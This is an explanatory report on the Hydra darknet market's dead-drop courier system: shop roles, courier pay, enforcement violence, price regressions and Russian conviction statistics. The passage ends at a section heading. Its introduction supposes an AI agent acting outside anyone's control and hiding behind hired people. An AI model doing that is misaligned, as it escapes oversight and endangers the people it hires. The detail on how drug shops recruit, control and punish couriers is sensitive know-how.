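# Hydra's Dead-Drop Couriers and Whether AI Agents Could Hide Behind Hired People

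## Hydra and dead-drop delivery

Hydra was a Russian-language darknet market that ran from 2015 until April 2022, when German police seized its servers. A darknet market is a trading website that people can reach only through anonymizing software such as Tor, which hides the location of the site's servers and visitors. Users pay in cryptocurrency. Drugs made up most of Hydra's trade, though The Moscow Times (2022) reported that fake documents, counterfeit money and cyberattacks were also for sale. Sellers on Western darknet markets mostly use the post, but Hydra's sellers hired couriers to leave packages in public places, and buyers learned the exact spot after paying. These hidden packages, which buyers collected without meeting the courier, are called dead drops, and spies have long used them.

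Russian courts imprisoned large numbers of couriers ("kladmen" in Russian), while the people running Hydra stayed largely out of reach for seven years. A common explanation is compartmentalization, in which each person knows only what the task requires and cannot identify the others, so a courier who has never met an employer has no name to give the police. Whether this explanation is right also matters outside the drug trade, because anyone who can send messages and money can hire strangers this way. Unseen recruiters on the messaging app Telegram have hired saboteurs in Europe, and people have begun to take paid errands from AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or payments. If compartmentalization does protect the employer, an AI agent acting outside anyone's control might also be able to hide behind hired people.

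### Two forums and a rival

Russia's first large darknet market, RAMP (the Russian Anonymous Marketplace), opened in 2012. Several online forums also hosted drug sales at the time, and two of them, LegalRC and WayAWay, jointly launched Hydra in 2015, according to *Hydra* (Goonetilleke, Knorre and Kuriksha, 2022), the most detailed academic study of the market.

*Breaking Klad*, a report for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (Daly and Shortis, 2024), describes cyberattacks, poached staff and leaks of personal details about the other side's people over the next two years. It attributes Hydra's advantage to supply. Hydra's backers had links to chemists in Russia and to Chinese makers of the raw chemicals for mephedrone and alpha-PVP, two synthetic stimulants that are cheap to produce at home. One Russian journalist told Daly and Shortis that the backers set out to sign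 the biggest producers to exclusive deals. After Russian police closed RAMP in 2017, Hydra had no serious competitor. To protect that position, its administrators, who ran the market's software, servers, rules and money, penalized sellers who opened on a rival site.

By the end, Hydra had about 17 million customer accounts and more than 19,000 seller accounts, according to Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, the BKA (2022), in *Illegaler Darknet-Marktplatz „Hydra Market“ abgeschaltet*. These are totals of accounts, not people, and Ducklin pointed out in *Darkweb drugs market Hydra taken offline by German police* that one buyer may well have held several. Goonetilleke and colleagues put the number of shops operating in April 2022 at a little over 4,500, about a quarter of the number of seller accounts.

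Turnover is a better guide to Hydra's size. The BKA put it at no less than €1.23 billion in 2020. The US tax authority's criminal investigators (IRS, 2022) estimated in *U.S. and German law enforcement investigation leads to shutdown of largest online darknet marketplace* that Hydra had received about $5.2 billion in cryptocurrency since 2015 and accounted for some 80% of all darknet-market cryptocurrency transactions in 2021. For comparison, published estimates of yearly revenue at Silk Road, the American market that made the type famous, run to about $100 million. The 80% is a share of darknet trade worldwide. Nobody has properly surveyed Hydra's share of the drugs sold in Russia, but the four people whom Goonetilleke and colleagues interviewed, three investigative journalists and a harm-reduction worker, thought Hydra was the most popular way to buy drugs in Moscow, Saint Petersburg and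 other big cities.

### One purchase, from payment to collection

A buyer opened the site through Tor, made a profile that required no real name, and filtered the listings by drug, city, shop and price. A listing for a package already in place gave its contents, its price and a rough location. The buyer then paid in bitcoin. Buyers without bitcoin could get it from exchange services on the site, and many paid for it in cash at the street terminals of QIWI, a Russian payment company. Goonetilleke and colleagues consider those terminals crucial to Hydra's popularity.

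Hydra held the buyer's payment in escrow until the deal was complete. The buyer received photographs and coordinates only after paying. Niko Vorobyov, who wrote a book on the drug trade and bought from Hydra himself, described one collection to The Record in *What comes after Hydra, the darknet marketplace that changed everything?*. The pictures came with badly drawn arrows pointing at a tree. He and three companions searched around it for five or ten minutes, then opened the packet to make sure it was theirs, because buyers could easily find a package meant for someone else.

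After that, the buyer had 24 hours to rate the purchase from 0 to 10. If they didn't, the software entered a 10, which partly explains why only 4% of orders scored lower. A buyer who found nothing at the spot could open a dispute, and the shop usually offered a refund, a discount or the location of another package. If the two sides could not agree, a moderator working for the market read their messages and ruled. A customer with a long record and few complaints was more likely to win, so buyers had a reason to keep one account for years, although one would expect people in this trade to discard accounts.

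All this talk ran through the site's own chat. Under the site's rules, sellers who tried to contact buyers elsewhere could be fined up to 2 bitcoin, and buyers who reported them were promised rewards. The motive was commercial, since the administrators earned no commission on sales made elsewhere. As a side effect, the people in a Hydra deal could not identify one another, and all their messages passed through one set of machines.

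### Why the package was already there

Dead drops are older than Russia's darknet markets. Daly and Shortis cite Russian court documents from 2010 in which retail dealers already used them. At first, a courier hid the package after someone had bought it. RAMP's sellers reversed the order, hiding stock in bulk and then selling the locations. A customer could now have the goods within hours. The change also removed a link between courier and customer, because a courier's trip no longer depended on a particular sale. But shops had to leave stock in parks and stairwells before they had a buyer, and somebody else might find it first. For wholesale quantities and rarer drugs, Hydra's shops mostly took the order before they hid anything.

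Until then many Russians had bought drugs by mail. Goonetilleke and colleagues trace the decline of the post to a 2014 law that required the postal service to inspect packages for illegal substances. Daly and Shortis's interviewees said the mail was slow and unreliable anyway, and that buying on the street carried a fair chance of arrest or robbery. Buying by mail also means giving the seller an address, a drawback for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. The law can explain why the post lost customers, but it cannot explain where dead drops came from, because the court cases are four years older. Daly and Shortis say they cannot be sure why the combination took hold in Russia in particular.

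Dead drops shifted the risk of delivery to the two people who had to visit the spot, the buyer and the courier. The courier went out repeatedly, carrying many packages at a time.

### The market and its shops

Hydra's administrators rented space to sellers and did not sell the drugs or employ the couriers themselves. As of March 2022, a seller paid roughly $300 to open a shop and $100 a month in rent, plus a commission, generally 5% but up to 10% for certain drugs. Shops could also bid each month for one of twenty front-page places, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. The intelligence firms Flashpoint and Chainalysis described Hydra as a host that profited as the intermediary, in a report quoted by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP).

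Each shop recruited its own couriers and set their pay. The Block (2021) found one shop offering 2,000 rubles for placing ten grams of mephedrone and 2,500 for two grams of cocaine. Together, the active shops had tens of thousands of couriers and online staff by the time Hydra closed, according to Daly and Shortis.

The administrators were not completely separate from the couriers' work. They supplied the software that shops used to assign packages to couriers, sold courses for couriers on the site, and offered a service for settling disputes between couriers and the shops that employed them. They ran the labour market and took a cut of the sales, but did not employ the couriers. An arrested courier who knew everything about the shop could therefore have described only a business that rented space on the site, and the shop also dealt with the administrators remotely and under a pseudonym.

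### A month of listings

The best measurement of the system covers 1 April to 2 May 2020. Goonetilleke and colleagues bought the data from an independent collector who had copied Hydra's listings every day and had also supplied journalists. The raw data had 31 million entries. The researchers excluded mail orders, and also pre-orders, because a shop could advertise the same pre-order in several sizes without having the goods for all of them. That left 2.8 million entries for packages that couriers had already hidden. Most were repeats, because an unsold package appeared again each day. Merging entries that matched on drug, shop, quantity and location left about 417,000 listed packages.

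Those packages were in 1,129 cities, towns and villages, in every region of Russia. Over 100 million people, 69% of the population, lived in a place where at least one was for sale.

The 417,000 figure is probably too low. One listing could stand for several identical packages in the same area, and the Russian investigative outlet Proekt has suggested that the true number could be up to five times higher. A rough comparison with turnover also suggests an undercount. The month's retail listings add up to about $23 million, whereas the BKA's turnover figure for 2020 averages more than €100 million a month. Wholesale trade and the market's other services account for some of that gap, though it is hard to say how much. However, some listings never lead to a sale, which would lower the number. One researcher estimated that 69% of listings on AlphaBay, a large Western market, led to a transaction.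 Goonetilleke and colleagues expect a higher rate on Hydra, since a shop that has already paid to hide a package has a strong incentive to sell it.

Hydra was a monopoly from the outside, but its sellers competed fiercely with one another. The data contain 4,907 sellers. The largest shop, Prazdn1k ("holiday"), had 2% of the month's retail volume and worked in 54 cities, while the median shop worked in one or two. Hydra's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, was 0.004, on a scale where 1 is a monopoly and values close to 0 mean many small sellers. Police who followed a courier to the owner of even the largest shop would have removed at most 2% of the trade.

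The same data give an idea of what hiding packages cost. If shops compete hard, price should sit close to cost, and cost has a part that grows with the weight of the drug and a part that every package carries whatever its size. For each type of drug the researchers therefore estimated

$$\text{price}_i = \alpha + \beta \cdot \text{weight}_i + \gamma_{s(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $i$ is a listing, $\beta$ is the price of each extra gram, $\gamma_{s(i)}$ allows for some shops being dearer than others, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the rest fails to explain. The interesting term is $\alpha$, the part of the price that would remain if the package weighed nothing. Goonetilleke and colleagues read it as the cost of the dead drop, chiefly the courier's pay, and for some drugs it came to more than half the price of the median package. That reading is a little generous. Anything else that does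 not grow with weight, such as the time spent answering a buyer, ends up in $\alpha$ as well, and so do discounts for larger quantities. Still, shops were evidently paying a great deal to have somebody else stand where the police could see them.

### The claim about arrested couriers

In January 2019, the security technologist Bruce Schneier brought this idea to a wide audience in *The Evolution of Darknets* (Schneier, 2019), which quotes at length from an essay on sellers who had left the darknet markets for private messaging channels and dead drops. The essay describes a business in which separate groups procure, sell and distribute the drugs, with no personal contact between the groups. It concludes that if a distributor is caught at a dead drop, there is "no trace to follow". The essay does not mention Hydra by name, but Vorobyov described Hydra to The Record in much the same terms, saying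 that the customer does not know the courier, the courier does not know the boss, and the boss does not know the supplier.

For Hydra, the claim is that arrested couriers could not lead police to the core, meaning the people, servers and money that an outer layer of workers shields. Hydra had a core at two levels. Each shop had an owner, a stock of drugs and a bitcoin balance. Above the shops, the administrators ran the servers and held everyone's escrow.

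The record is consistent with couriers having shielded the people above them, but it would be the same if police had never looked for those people. Daly and Shortis report that young couriers received long sentences while senior figures evaded the police. On the day of the seizure, the BKA described the market's operators and administrators as still unknown, though US prosecutors charged one Russian that day over the running of the servers. Goonetilleke and colleagues know of no Russian attempt to shut Hydra down. Several of the people Daly and Shortis interviewed suspected that officers met their targets by arresting whoever was easiest to see, and had neither the skills nor much reason to go further.

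The essay's conclusion also treats a courier's ignorance of the employer's identity as if it meant that the employer left no trace, which is a much stronger claim. A courier can have no idea who the employer is and still carry a phone full of the employer's messages, and any money the courier received came from somewhere. How far apart the two claims are depends on whom couriers dealt with inside the shop and on what happened when investigators tried to work upward from an arrest.

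## Who knew whom in a Hydra drug shop

In April 2024 the owner of an online drug shop answered questions from Daly and Shortis over an encrypted messaging app. He had run the shop for five years, first on Hydra, then through Telegram, and finally on Kraken, one of the markets that took over Hydra's trade. Before that he had owned a small legal business. He started by buying a wholesale batch of mephedrone and hiring one courier. Five years later he had forty couriers in two cities, three warehouses whose staff packed the drugs, three shop operators, a trainer for new couriers, and a "troubleshooter" whose duties he did not explain. The shop took in 80 to 90 million rubles a year, or roughly $900,000. He avoided Moscow because he thought a shop there would be easier to notice.

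The owner of a large shop on Kraken claimed to have 300 employees and 15 managers. His figures date from the Kraken period, and nobody can check an anonymous owner's account, but shops had much the same jobs in the Hydra years. A woman who opened a shop on Hydra with 100,000 rubles employed an operator, a wholesaler, a chemist and six couriers.

### Five jobs

Goods and messages moved through a shop by different routes. Daly and Shortis include a chart of a typical shop, based on information from TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments and employs Shortis. In the chart, one kind of line connects people who talk to each other and another connects people who leave drugs for each other.

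Carriers moved drugs in bulk between regions, often straight from the producer. One shop quoted about 500,000 rubles for a week of this work, while a journalist put the average at 200,000 rubles a trip. The forty-courier shop didn't need its own carriers because its suppliers arranged the transport.

Wholesalers ran the warehouses, which were usually rented garages or homes. They left stock for couriers in bulk packages of, for example, 100 to 200 grams. Since a wholesaler might hold many kilos, shops often gave the job to couriers who had proved reliable. One journalist said the job could pay up to 2 million rubles a month.

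Couriers collected a bulk package, divided it up if the wholesaler hadn't, hid the pieces, and uploaded photographs and directions for each one.

Shop operators worked online, often from home. They told couriers where to find the bulk packages, helped buyers find their purchases, handled disputes, and passed messages between the couriers, the wholesalers and the owner. Daly and Shortis interviewed a man in his early twenties who had done this for a Moscow shop on two of the later markets. He got the job because he was active in the shop's Telegram channel, and he claimed he earned 5% of sales, plus a bonus for each courier he recruited.

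Owners controlled the suppliers, the pay and the bitcoin. Some hired managers, and others did everything themselves. The owner of the forty-courier shop said he spent hardly any time on management.

Hydra's software reflected these jobs. According to Goonetilleke and colleagues, a shop could have three kinds of staff account. One could assign roles, change the shop's settings and move its money, another handled buyers' requests and disputes, and the third was for couriers, to whom the system assigned packages automatically. So couriers knew little about the rest of the business partly because their accounts didn't give them access to it, as in an ordinary office. The people who ran the market's servers had no such restriction, at least in principle.

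The table sets out what followed from these contacts. Its claims about what an arrest could reveal are inferences from who dealt with whom, except for the carriers, where Daly and Shortis describe the danger themselves.

| Role | Dealt with | Knew about the others | What an arrest could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | A shop operator, by chat | The operator's screen name; the places for collecting stock and hiding packages | Packages still in place; the chat with the operator; how the pay arrived; perhaps the spot for the next bulk package |
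| Wholesaler | Operators, managers and carriers | Stock levels, deliveries, the places where couriers collected | The warehouse and its contents; the carrier's deliveries; the couriers who came to collect |
| Carrier | Producers or suppliers, and wholesalers | Where the drugs came from and where they went | Both ends of the route; police could take over the carrier's drops and wait for other staff |
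| Shop operator | Couriers, buyers, wholesalers, and the owner or a manager | Everyone's screen names and work, and some couriers' real names | The list of couriers; stock locations; the chat with the owner |
| Owner | Operators or managers, and suppliers | The money and the suppliers, but little about individual couriers | The bitcoin; the suppliers; control of the shop's account on the market |

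The courier's row supports the usual claim about Hydra, as far as names go. A courier who wanted to help the police could give them a screen name and some locations. But somebody from the warehouse had been to one of those locations and might return, so the police had at least one more lead to follow.

The shop operator was probably the most informative person to arrest, being in touch with everyone, but operators were hard to arrest because they never had to carry anything. Wholesalers and carriers knew less, but they had to move drugs by hand, and carriers were also close to the producer. An investigator starting from the street would therefore do better to follow the drugs than the messages, if the shop kept using the same people and places for long enough.

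Promotion weakened the separation between the jobs. Couriers became wholesalers, operators and chemists, and it was not unusual for them to end up owning shops. Daly and Shortis interviewed an owner with more than 10,000 sales on Kraken who had been a courier, an operator and a wholesaler for somebody else. People like him had seen several layers of a former employer's business, although they may still not have known anyone's name. Shops had to accept some of this because their own couriers were among the best candidates for trustworthy wholesalers.

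### What the shop had on its couriers

Most new couriers had to put down a small deposit, which they would lose if they ran off with the drugs. Those who could not afford it could instead send the shop photographs of their identity documents. Daly and Shortis do not say how many did this, but the couriers with the least money were therefore the most likely to have given their names to an anonymous employer.

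The owner of the forty-courier shop had little idea who his couriers were, though he gathered from colleagues that most were men in their twenties. He and the couriers were hidden from each other, and whatever the business knew about them would have been with the staff who dealt with them. The former Moscow operator said he "took an active role" in finding couriers who had repeatedly cheated the shop, using their passport details and "certain services", which he did not name. Goonetilleke and colleagues mention that Hydra's smaller trades included looking up personal information in databases closed to the public. A shop that had a courier's name from a passport could therefore have bought more information about the courier from another seller on Hydra.

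Shops could still punish couriers who had paid the deposit and kept their documents to themselves. Some shops sent the courier to collect a package and had hired men waiting there. The shop didn't need to know the courier's name, because couriers went where the operator told them as long as they believed there was work to do.

The operator admitted to Daly and Shortis that he had secretly skimmed money from the shop's bitcoin transactions. The shop accused him of cheating it, but he left unharmed. Daly and Shortis don't say why, and it may just have been luck. But he worked online and had no reason to turn up anywhere, so the ambush that worked on couriers would not have worked on him. Much the same things seem to have exposed workers to the shop as to the police.

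### Keeping strangers honest

A shop had to hand valuable goods to people its owner had never met and could not sue. Prices from the interviews show how tempting it was to steal the goods. By 2024 a kilogram of mephedrone cost a shop about 700,000 rubles, so a 100-gram bulk package cost 70,000. The former Moscow operator said couriers earned an average of 800 rubles for each package they hid, so a courier would have to hide almost ninety packages to earn what the shop had paid for one bulk package. Selling that package by the gram would bring in at least 230,000 rubles, at the lowest retail price an owner quoted. A small deposit would not come close to covering the package's value, and a larger one would have put off most applicants, who tended to be young and short of money.

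The prospect of more work covered some of the gap. A courier in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, where similar shops now operate, told Daly and Shortis that couriers who worked longer were trusted with more and earned bigger bonuses. The Moscow shop once bribed police to release one of its most efficient couriers after an arrest.

The shop also depended on its customers to find out whether a courier had done good work, so the buyers were in effect unpaid inspectors. Goonetilleke and colleagues analysed 325,000 Hydra reviews from January 2019 to February 2022, a fraction of the site's total. Nearly all the ratings were 10, but the text was more informative. The word for "location" and the slang for a quick pick-up each appeared in 16% of the reviews, and about 5% mentioned the courier. Reviews with a rating of 0 were three times as long as the average, and more than a quarter of them contained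 the word for a package that the buyer could not find.

Buyers were not very reliable inspectors. When a buyer reported an empty spot, the courier might never have hidden anything or might have written poor directions. But a thief or the police might also have found the package first, it might have come loose and fallen, or the buyer might be lying to get a refund. Thieves who searched likely hiding places were common enough to have a nickname, "seagulls". Over chat, the shop could hardly tell these cases apart, so in some shops the courier paid regardless. The courier in Bishkek said the worst part of the job was that the shop took the cost of missing packages out of their pay. This rule gives couriers a reason to take care, but it also charges honest ones for other people's thefts, and presumably some of them quit over it.

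Hydra's administrators had a similar problem with the shops and handled it similarly. Sellers had to keep their positive reviews above 90% and could not withdraw any bitcoin until they had completed 50 sales, according to The Block's *Exploring Hydra, the post-Soviet black market* (2021). The withheld money worked much like a courier's deposit. Fines started at 25,000 rubles (about $340) for hiding packages too close together and reached several hundred thousand rubles for more serious breaches. A shop could pass some of this pressure down to its couriers, since customers rated the packages the couriers hid.

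### Hired violence

Shops hired enforcers, known in Russian slang as "sportsmen", to punish couriers who stole, drew too many complaints or in some cases just tried to quit. They advertised on forums and Telegram. Some worked for a single shop and others for anyone who paid. They beat couriers, often breaking fingers, and filmed the beatings. Daly and Shortis found Telegram groups with as many as 2,000 of these videos, which shops used to frighten the rest of their staff. At least one courier has died of the injuries.

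The violence is at odds with a common argument for online drug markets, that buyers and sellers who never meet cannot hurt each other. Goonetilleke and colleagues make a version of this argument, although they say they have no figures on Hydra's effect on crime. It may well hold between rival dealers, and Daly and Shortis agree that the system leaves less room for turf wars. But it leaves out the staff, whose employer has never met them, cannot go to court, and so has few ways to enforce an agreement. Daly and Shortis know of nothing comparable on Western markets, where a seller who uses the post can work alone or with a few people.

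Enforcers were cheap. In March 2024 Russia's interior ministry released a video of two young men in Cheboksary setting fire to the door of a flat, after writing on it that somebody called Oleg should return the stash. A shop had allegedly paid them 10,000 rubles, about $100. The risk that enforcers added was probably a bigger drawback for shops than their pay. Each one was another stranger with instructions on his phone, who committed a conspicuous crime against someone who could describe it and then published the evidence. Russian courts have convicted many of them. In Belarus, police arrested a team of 14 people aged 17 to 25 in 2023, and the case against them includes the claim that shop owners had sent them the victims' passport details. If that is right, the documents that gave shops a hold over their couriers also became evidence linking the shops to the attacks.

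Compartmentalization made all this necessary. A small dealer who employs two friends knows where they live, hears when one of them is in trouble, and can judge whether a story about a lost package is true. The owner of a shop with forty anonymous couriers had given up that knowledge for his own protection, and he needed deposits, reviews, a trainer and perhaps hired men to make up for it. He did not mention violence to Daly and Shortis, and the troubleshooter may have done something different. These substitutes cost money, and several created additional records.

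### Pay and turnover

The owner of the forty-courier shop said that only one of the people who had worked there a year earlier remained. When couriers disappear, "you don't know where they went," he said. He supposed that they had overdosed, stolen the drugs or been caught. He was talking about couriers at the time, so his count may not have included operators and warehouse staff.

He would have needed to know which of the three it was. If a courier had stolen the stock, the shop had lost some mephedrone. If the police had arrested the courier, they also had the phone, and perhaps the location of the next bulk package. To the owner, both cases looked like someone who had stopped answering messages. The anonymity that kept the couriers from identifying him also kept him from learning that the police had come closer.

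With turnover like that, a shop with forty couriers has to find at least three new ones every month, which helps explain why it needed a full trainer and why operators earned bonuses for recruits. Many couriers had been customers first. A Russian lawyer who represents people charged with drug offences told Daly and Shortis that most of the couriers he meets are between 18 and 25 and want money for a drug habit, for debts, to leave home, or to buy things like phones and bicycles. One advertisement that The Block found on Hydra, though, asked for basic computer skills, "cool-headedness and orderliness" and the ability to write clearly, which makes sense because a muddled description could lead to a refund.

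The search for couriers has since spread abroad. RFE/RL's *How Kyrgyz Citizens Are Recruited As Drug Couriers In Russia* covers posters in Bishkek that offered jobs in Russia, and one "employer" told reporters that the work involved drugs. *Kyrgyz migrants become drug mules to Russia* (Rozanskij 2025) describes notices that promised twice the average Kyrgyz monthly salary for one week. Neither source names a market or a shop, so they are evidence of demand for couriers but not of how Hydra's shops found them.

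Courier pay rose over time. One of the owners had earned about 300 rubles per package as a courier for a Hydra shop in 2018. In interviews from 2023 and 2024, the going rate was 800 to 1,000 rubles. A former courier said a courier could make 50,000 rubles a week, more than twice the average Russian wage, "without any stress" by hiding 10 to 15 packages a day.

The 50,000 rubles a week quoted in recruitment advertisements can't have been typical, at least in the forty-courier shop. If all forty had earned that much, their pay would have come to 104 million rubles a year, more than the shop's entire revenue. The owner also said that the shop sold about 400 grams on a good Friday and much less on other days, so on the best day of the week each courier had an average of ten grams to hide. Most of the forty probably worked only now and then, or had signed up and done very little, and the advertisements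 were probably quoting what a busy courier could make in a good week.

### What it cost to hide a package

Hydra's prices give another way of measuring all this, through the regression in which Goonetilleke and colleagues separated the cost of the dead drop from the cost of the drug. The method is easiest to see with two packages of the same drug from the same shop. If one gram costs $25 and two grams cost $33, the second gram adds $8, and the other $17 of the one-gram price must be paying for something besides the drug. Their regression does this for thousands of listings at once. For amphetamine in Moscow in April 2020 it gives

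$$\text{price} \approx 17.16 + 7.67 \times \text{grams}$$

in dollars, where the $17.16 is the fixed part. Apart from strong competition, they assume that delivery cost every shop about the same, and that one shop's amphetamine was much like another's.

They report results for six drugs. The shares in the table are calculated from their figures, using the national median package size.

| Drug | Fixed part of the price | Each extra gram | Median package | Fixed part as share of price |
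|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamine | $17.16 | $7.67 | 2 g | 53% |
| Mephedrone | $15.84 | $13.24 | 2 g | 37% |
| Hashish | $17.26 | $17.72 | 2 g | 33% |
| Heroin | $14.02 | $36.09 | 1 g | 28% |
| Cannabis buds | $13.75 | $19.71 | 2 g | 26% |
| Cocaine | $32.42 | $97.50 | 1 g | 25% |

According to the paper's summary, distribution accounts for more than half of the median price "for some drugs", but among these six that is true only of amphetamine, the cheapest by weight. Goonetilleke and colleagues also put the share for cocaine at about a third. This looks like a slip, because the fixed part, $32, is a third of the price added by each gram of cocaine but only a quarter of the $130 total for a one-gram package. The share also depends heavily on package size. For amphetamine, the fixed part is 69% of the price of one gram and 31% of the price of five grams.

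The estimates are also less precise than they look. The standard error on the $17.16 is 8 cents, but the sample seems to include the same packages many times. The cocaine estimate for Moscow uses 44,558 listings, while the researchers counted only 20,538 distinct cocaine packages in all of Russia that month. Packages that stayed unsold for days therefore probably get too much weight.

Courier pay offers a rough check on these estimates. Goonetilleke and colleagues say that their figures are close to the rates in courier advertisements on a market that became popular after Hydra. The shop whose rates The Block published paid 2,500 rubles to place two grams of cocaine, or about $34 at 74 rubles to the dollar, close to the estimated $32. It paid 2,000 rubles, or about $27, for a ten-gram package of mephedrone, well above the estimated $16. Couriers apparently earned more for larger packages,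 and the method would count that extra pay as part of the price of the drug. For ordinary packages, the estimate may instead be higher than the courier's pay. The mephedrone estimate comes to about 1,170 rubles, and the 300 rubles that one courier earned in 2018 would cover only a quarter of it, even allowing for some growth in pay by 2020. The rest would have to cover the wholesaler's work, lost packages, refunds and the other costs in the fixed part.

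A gram of cocaine is no harder to carry than a gram of heroin, yet its fixed cost was more than twice as high. Goonetilleke and colleagues suggest that couriers hid cocaine in central districts with more police, that they took more trouble over the hiding place, and that shops paid them extra so they would not be tempted to keep it. The data cannot show how much each reason contributed. If the last reason accounts for even a few dollars, buyers paid extra on every package because the shop did not know its own staff.

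Well-informed workers would demand pay that made up for the chance of a long prison sentence. According to Daly and Shortis, courier advertisements usually exaggerated both the earnings and the safety of the work, and most of the people who answered them were young. Few stayed for a year, so most of the experienced couriers who might have warned newcomers had left. To the extent that recruits underestimated the risk, shops got their protection for less money, and couriers stopped by the police bore a loss that buyers would otherwise have covered through higher prices.

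## Courier arrests and how far up they led

A lawyer told Daly and Shortis that Russian police regularly patrol the places where couriers like to hide packages, and that some officers wait on the outskirts of cities for people who turn up with shovels. They may arrest a courier, a customer or a thief. Couriers run the greatest risk, according to Alex Knorre, one of the three researchers behind the academic study of Hydra. They spend the most time outdoors with drugs on them, so they are the most likely to meet an officer who stops them, looks through their phone and then starts searching.

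Arresting a courier still takes some luck. In Salon's *Russia's dark web markets prove the drug war can't be won*, a courier who blogs as Puff-Puff says police once stopped her car just after she had collected a bulk package in a forest. They checked her documents, looked in the boot, missed the drugs and let her go. If they had found the package, they would also have had her phone and the shop's messages on it. It is fairly easy to find out what happened to arrested couriers, but much harder to find out what happened to their phones.

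### Possession and sale

Russian prosecutors usually charge customers under Article 228 of the criminal code, which covers buying, keeping, carrying or making drugs without intending to sell them. They usually charge couriers under Article 228.1, which covers producing, selling or sending drugs. *Будь внимателен! Огради своих близких от наркоторговцев!* ("Be careful! Protect your loved ones from drug dealers!"), a leaflet for parents on a Russian school's website, says that courts regard a courier's work as selling or sending drugs, and that the sentence runs from four years to life depending on the weight.

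An amount counts as "large" from 2.5 grams of heroin or 1 gram of amphetamine. The median amphetamine package on Hydra held 2 grams, so a courier carrying just one was already over the threshold. A bulk package of 100 grams was 100 times the threshold.

A courier who also used drugs could claim that the packages were for personal use. The Supreme Court of Russia's *Обзор судебной практики по делам о преступлениях* (2024), a review of recent drug judgments, describes one such dispute. In May 2017 two people, L. and K., collected heroin from a location they had been given and set off for Moscow with it on an accomplice's instructions. Police detained them and found six wraps on K., totalling 11.18 grams. One appeal court did not accept that the two meant to sell the heroin. The Supreme Court holds that the quantity, the ready-made packaging and the results of police surveillance can prove an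 intent to sell, and that a defendant's addiction does not rule it out. A courier caught with a dozen identical packages would therefore be unlikely to succeed with a claim of personal use.

Daly and Shortis report that terms of five to ten years are common and that the maximum is 15, but that maximum applies to possession, and sentences for selling go higher. The Supreme Court of Russia (2025) considered the appeals of two St Petersburg men with no previous convictions who had each been sentenced to 16 years. The Supreme Court of Russia (2026) heard a man from Kaliningrad who had received 11 years on his main charge. These sentences were for selling, not necessarily as a courier, but the known couriers' terms are comparable. One courier was 18 when police caught him, after four months in the job, and he got 13 years. His mother said that he had become thin and pale and sewed backpacks six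 days a week. Another was serving seven years in Altai when a local news site interviewed him in 2019. He had left the army and noticed a recruitment advertisement while buying drugs online. Arseny Levinson, a lawyer whose legal aid service specializes in young people on drug charges, says that drug prisoners also find it harder than most prisoners to get out early.

In May 2026 Russia's Supreme Court sent parliament a bill to shorten prison sentences for drug possession. It would cut the maximum for a large amount from ten years to five, and for an especially large amount from 15 to ten, and would abolish the minimum for both. According to Meduza's *Russia’s Supreme Court proposes reducing prison sentences for large-scale drug possession* (2026), the judges noted that courts already imprison only a third of the people they convict of possessing a large amount. The bill covers only people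 who did not intend to sell, so a courier caught with the same amount would not benefit.

### How many, and how young

Nobody seems to have counted the couriers arrested for working on Hydra. Russian courts sort drug convictions by article of the criminal code, weight and age, and record whether a seller used the internet, but not which market the seller used. National figures are the nearest substitute, but they include everyone from street dealers to laboratory owners. The Supreme Court's review gives these totals of people convicted.

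| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All drug offences | over 75,000 | 73,600 |
| Article 228 (possession) | 57,500 | 53,800 |
| Article 228.1 (production, sale, sending) | 18,600 | 20,800 |
| Grave and especially grave drug offences | over 41,600 | over 42,500 |
| Share aged 18 to 29 | 35.6% | 35% |
| Share under 18 at the time of the offence | 2% | 1.7% |

The rows for the two articles add up to more than the total because courts may convict one person under both.

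In 2023, 47.2% of the people convicted of selling had used the internet or another network to do it, which makes about 9,800 people if the share is applied to all Article 228.1 convictions. Hydra had closed by then. For 2021, its last full year, the judges' growth rates imply roughly 16,900 Article 228.1 convictions, and the same share would make about 8,000 people who had sold online. The true number was probably lower, since the judges describe online selling as more and more common. The estimate also includes operators, owners and people who sold through Telegram without any darknet market. Still, couriers for Hydra and its smaller competitors probably accounted for thousands of convictions a year.

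Convictions for possession fell from 2022 to 2023 while convictions for selling rose, and convictions for selling as part of an organized group rose by 31.4%. Couriers can be convicted as members of a group too, so this increase does not by itself show that police were reaching further into the shops. The court that tried L. and K. found that they had conspired with each other and with "unidentified persons", including the person who told them where to collect the heroin. Prosecutors can therefore prove a conspiracy without having found the people who ran it, and they may have done so in many of the organized-group cases.

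Knorre estimates that most couriers are between 16 and 23. Levinson calculated from official statistics that more than half of the people convicted of drug trafficking are 18 to 25. The lower figure in the table, 35%, is a share of all drug convictions, most of which are for possession. Daly and Shortis cite the Russian news outlet Mediazona's counts of 10,771 people under 29 convicted of selling drugs in 2018 and 3,605 teenagers imprisoned for drug offences from 2013 to 2020, or about 450 a year. Only some of those teenagers can have been Hydra's couriers, because the count starts two years before Hydra opened and includes possession.

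Hydra's couriers entered a system that already handled many minor drug offenders. Russia was imprisoning large numbers of people for drugs before Hydra existed, and the number of drug prisoners almost tripled between 2000 and 2017. On the eve of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, they made up a quarter of Russia's 467,000 prisoners, or nearly 120,000 people, compared with an average of 17% in Europe.

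The figures become patchier after 2023. According to Interior Ministry figures in a dissertation by Zheleznyak, police recorded 198,000 drug crimes in 2024, including 94,645 offences under Article 228.1 that involved the internet or other information technology. The latter figure is almost ten times the estimated number of people convicted of selling online in 2023. Much of the gap must come from counting offences instead of people. In one case in the Supreme Court's review, a man faced three counts for sales on three dates. Some recorded offences presumably have no suspect, since a package that police find in a drainpipe is evidence of a crime even if nobody knows who left it.

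The courts' statistical department published figures for only the first half of 2025, which IStories' *Russia Breaks “Treason” Sentences Record* (2025) used that October. The department missed its 20 April 2026 deadline for the second half. The next day, The Moscow Times' *Russia Removes 2 Decades of Court Statistics From Public Access* (2026) reported that the department's whole archive had disappeared from its website. The researchers in The Insider's *Rights groups say Russia convicted more than 2,000 people on “terrorism” charges* compiled their own 2025 total for terrorism verdicts, but no similar count of drug cases seems to exist.

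### Arrests above the courier

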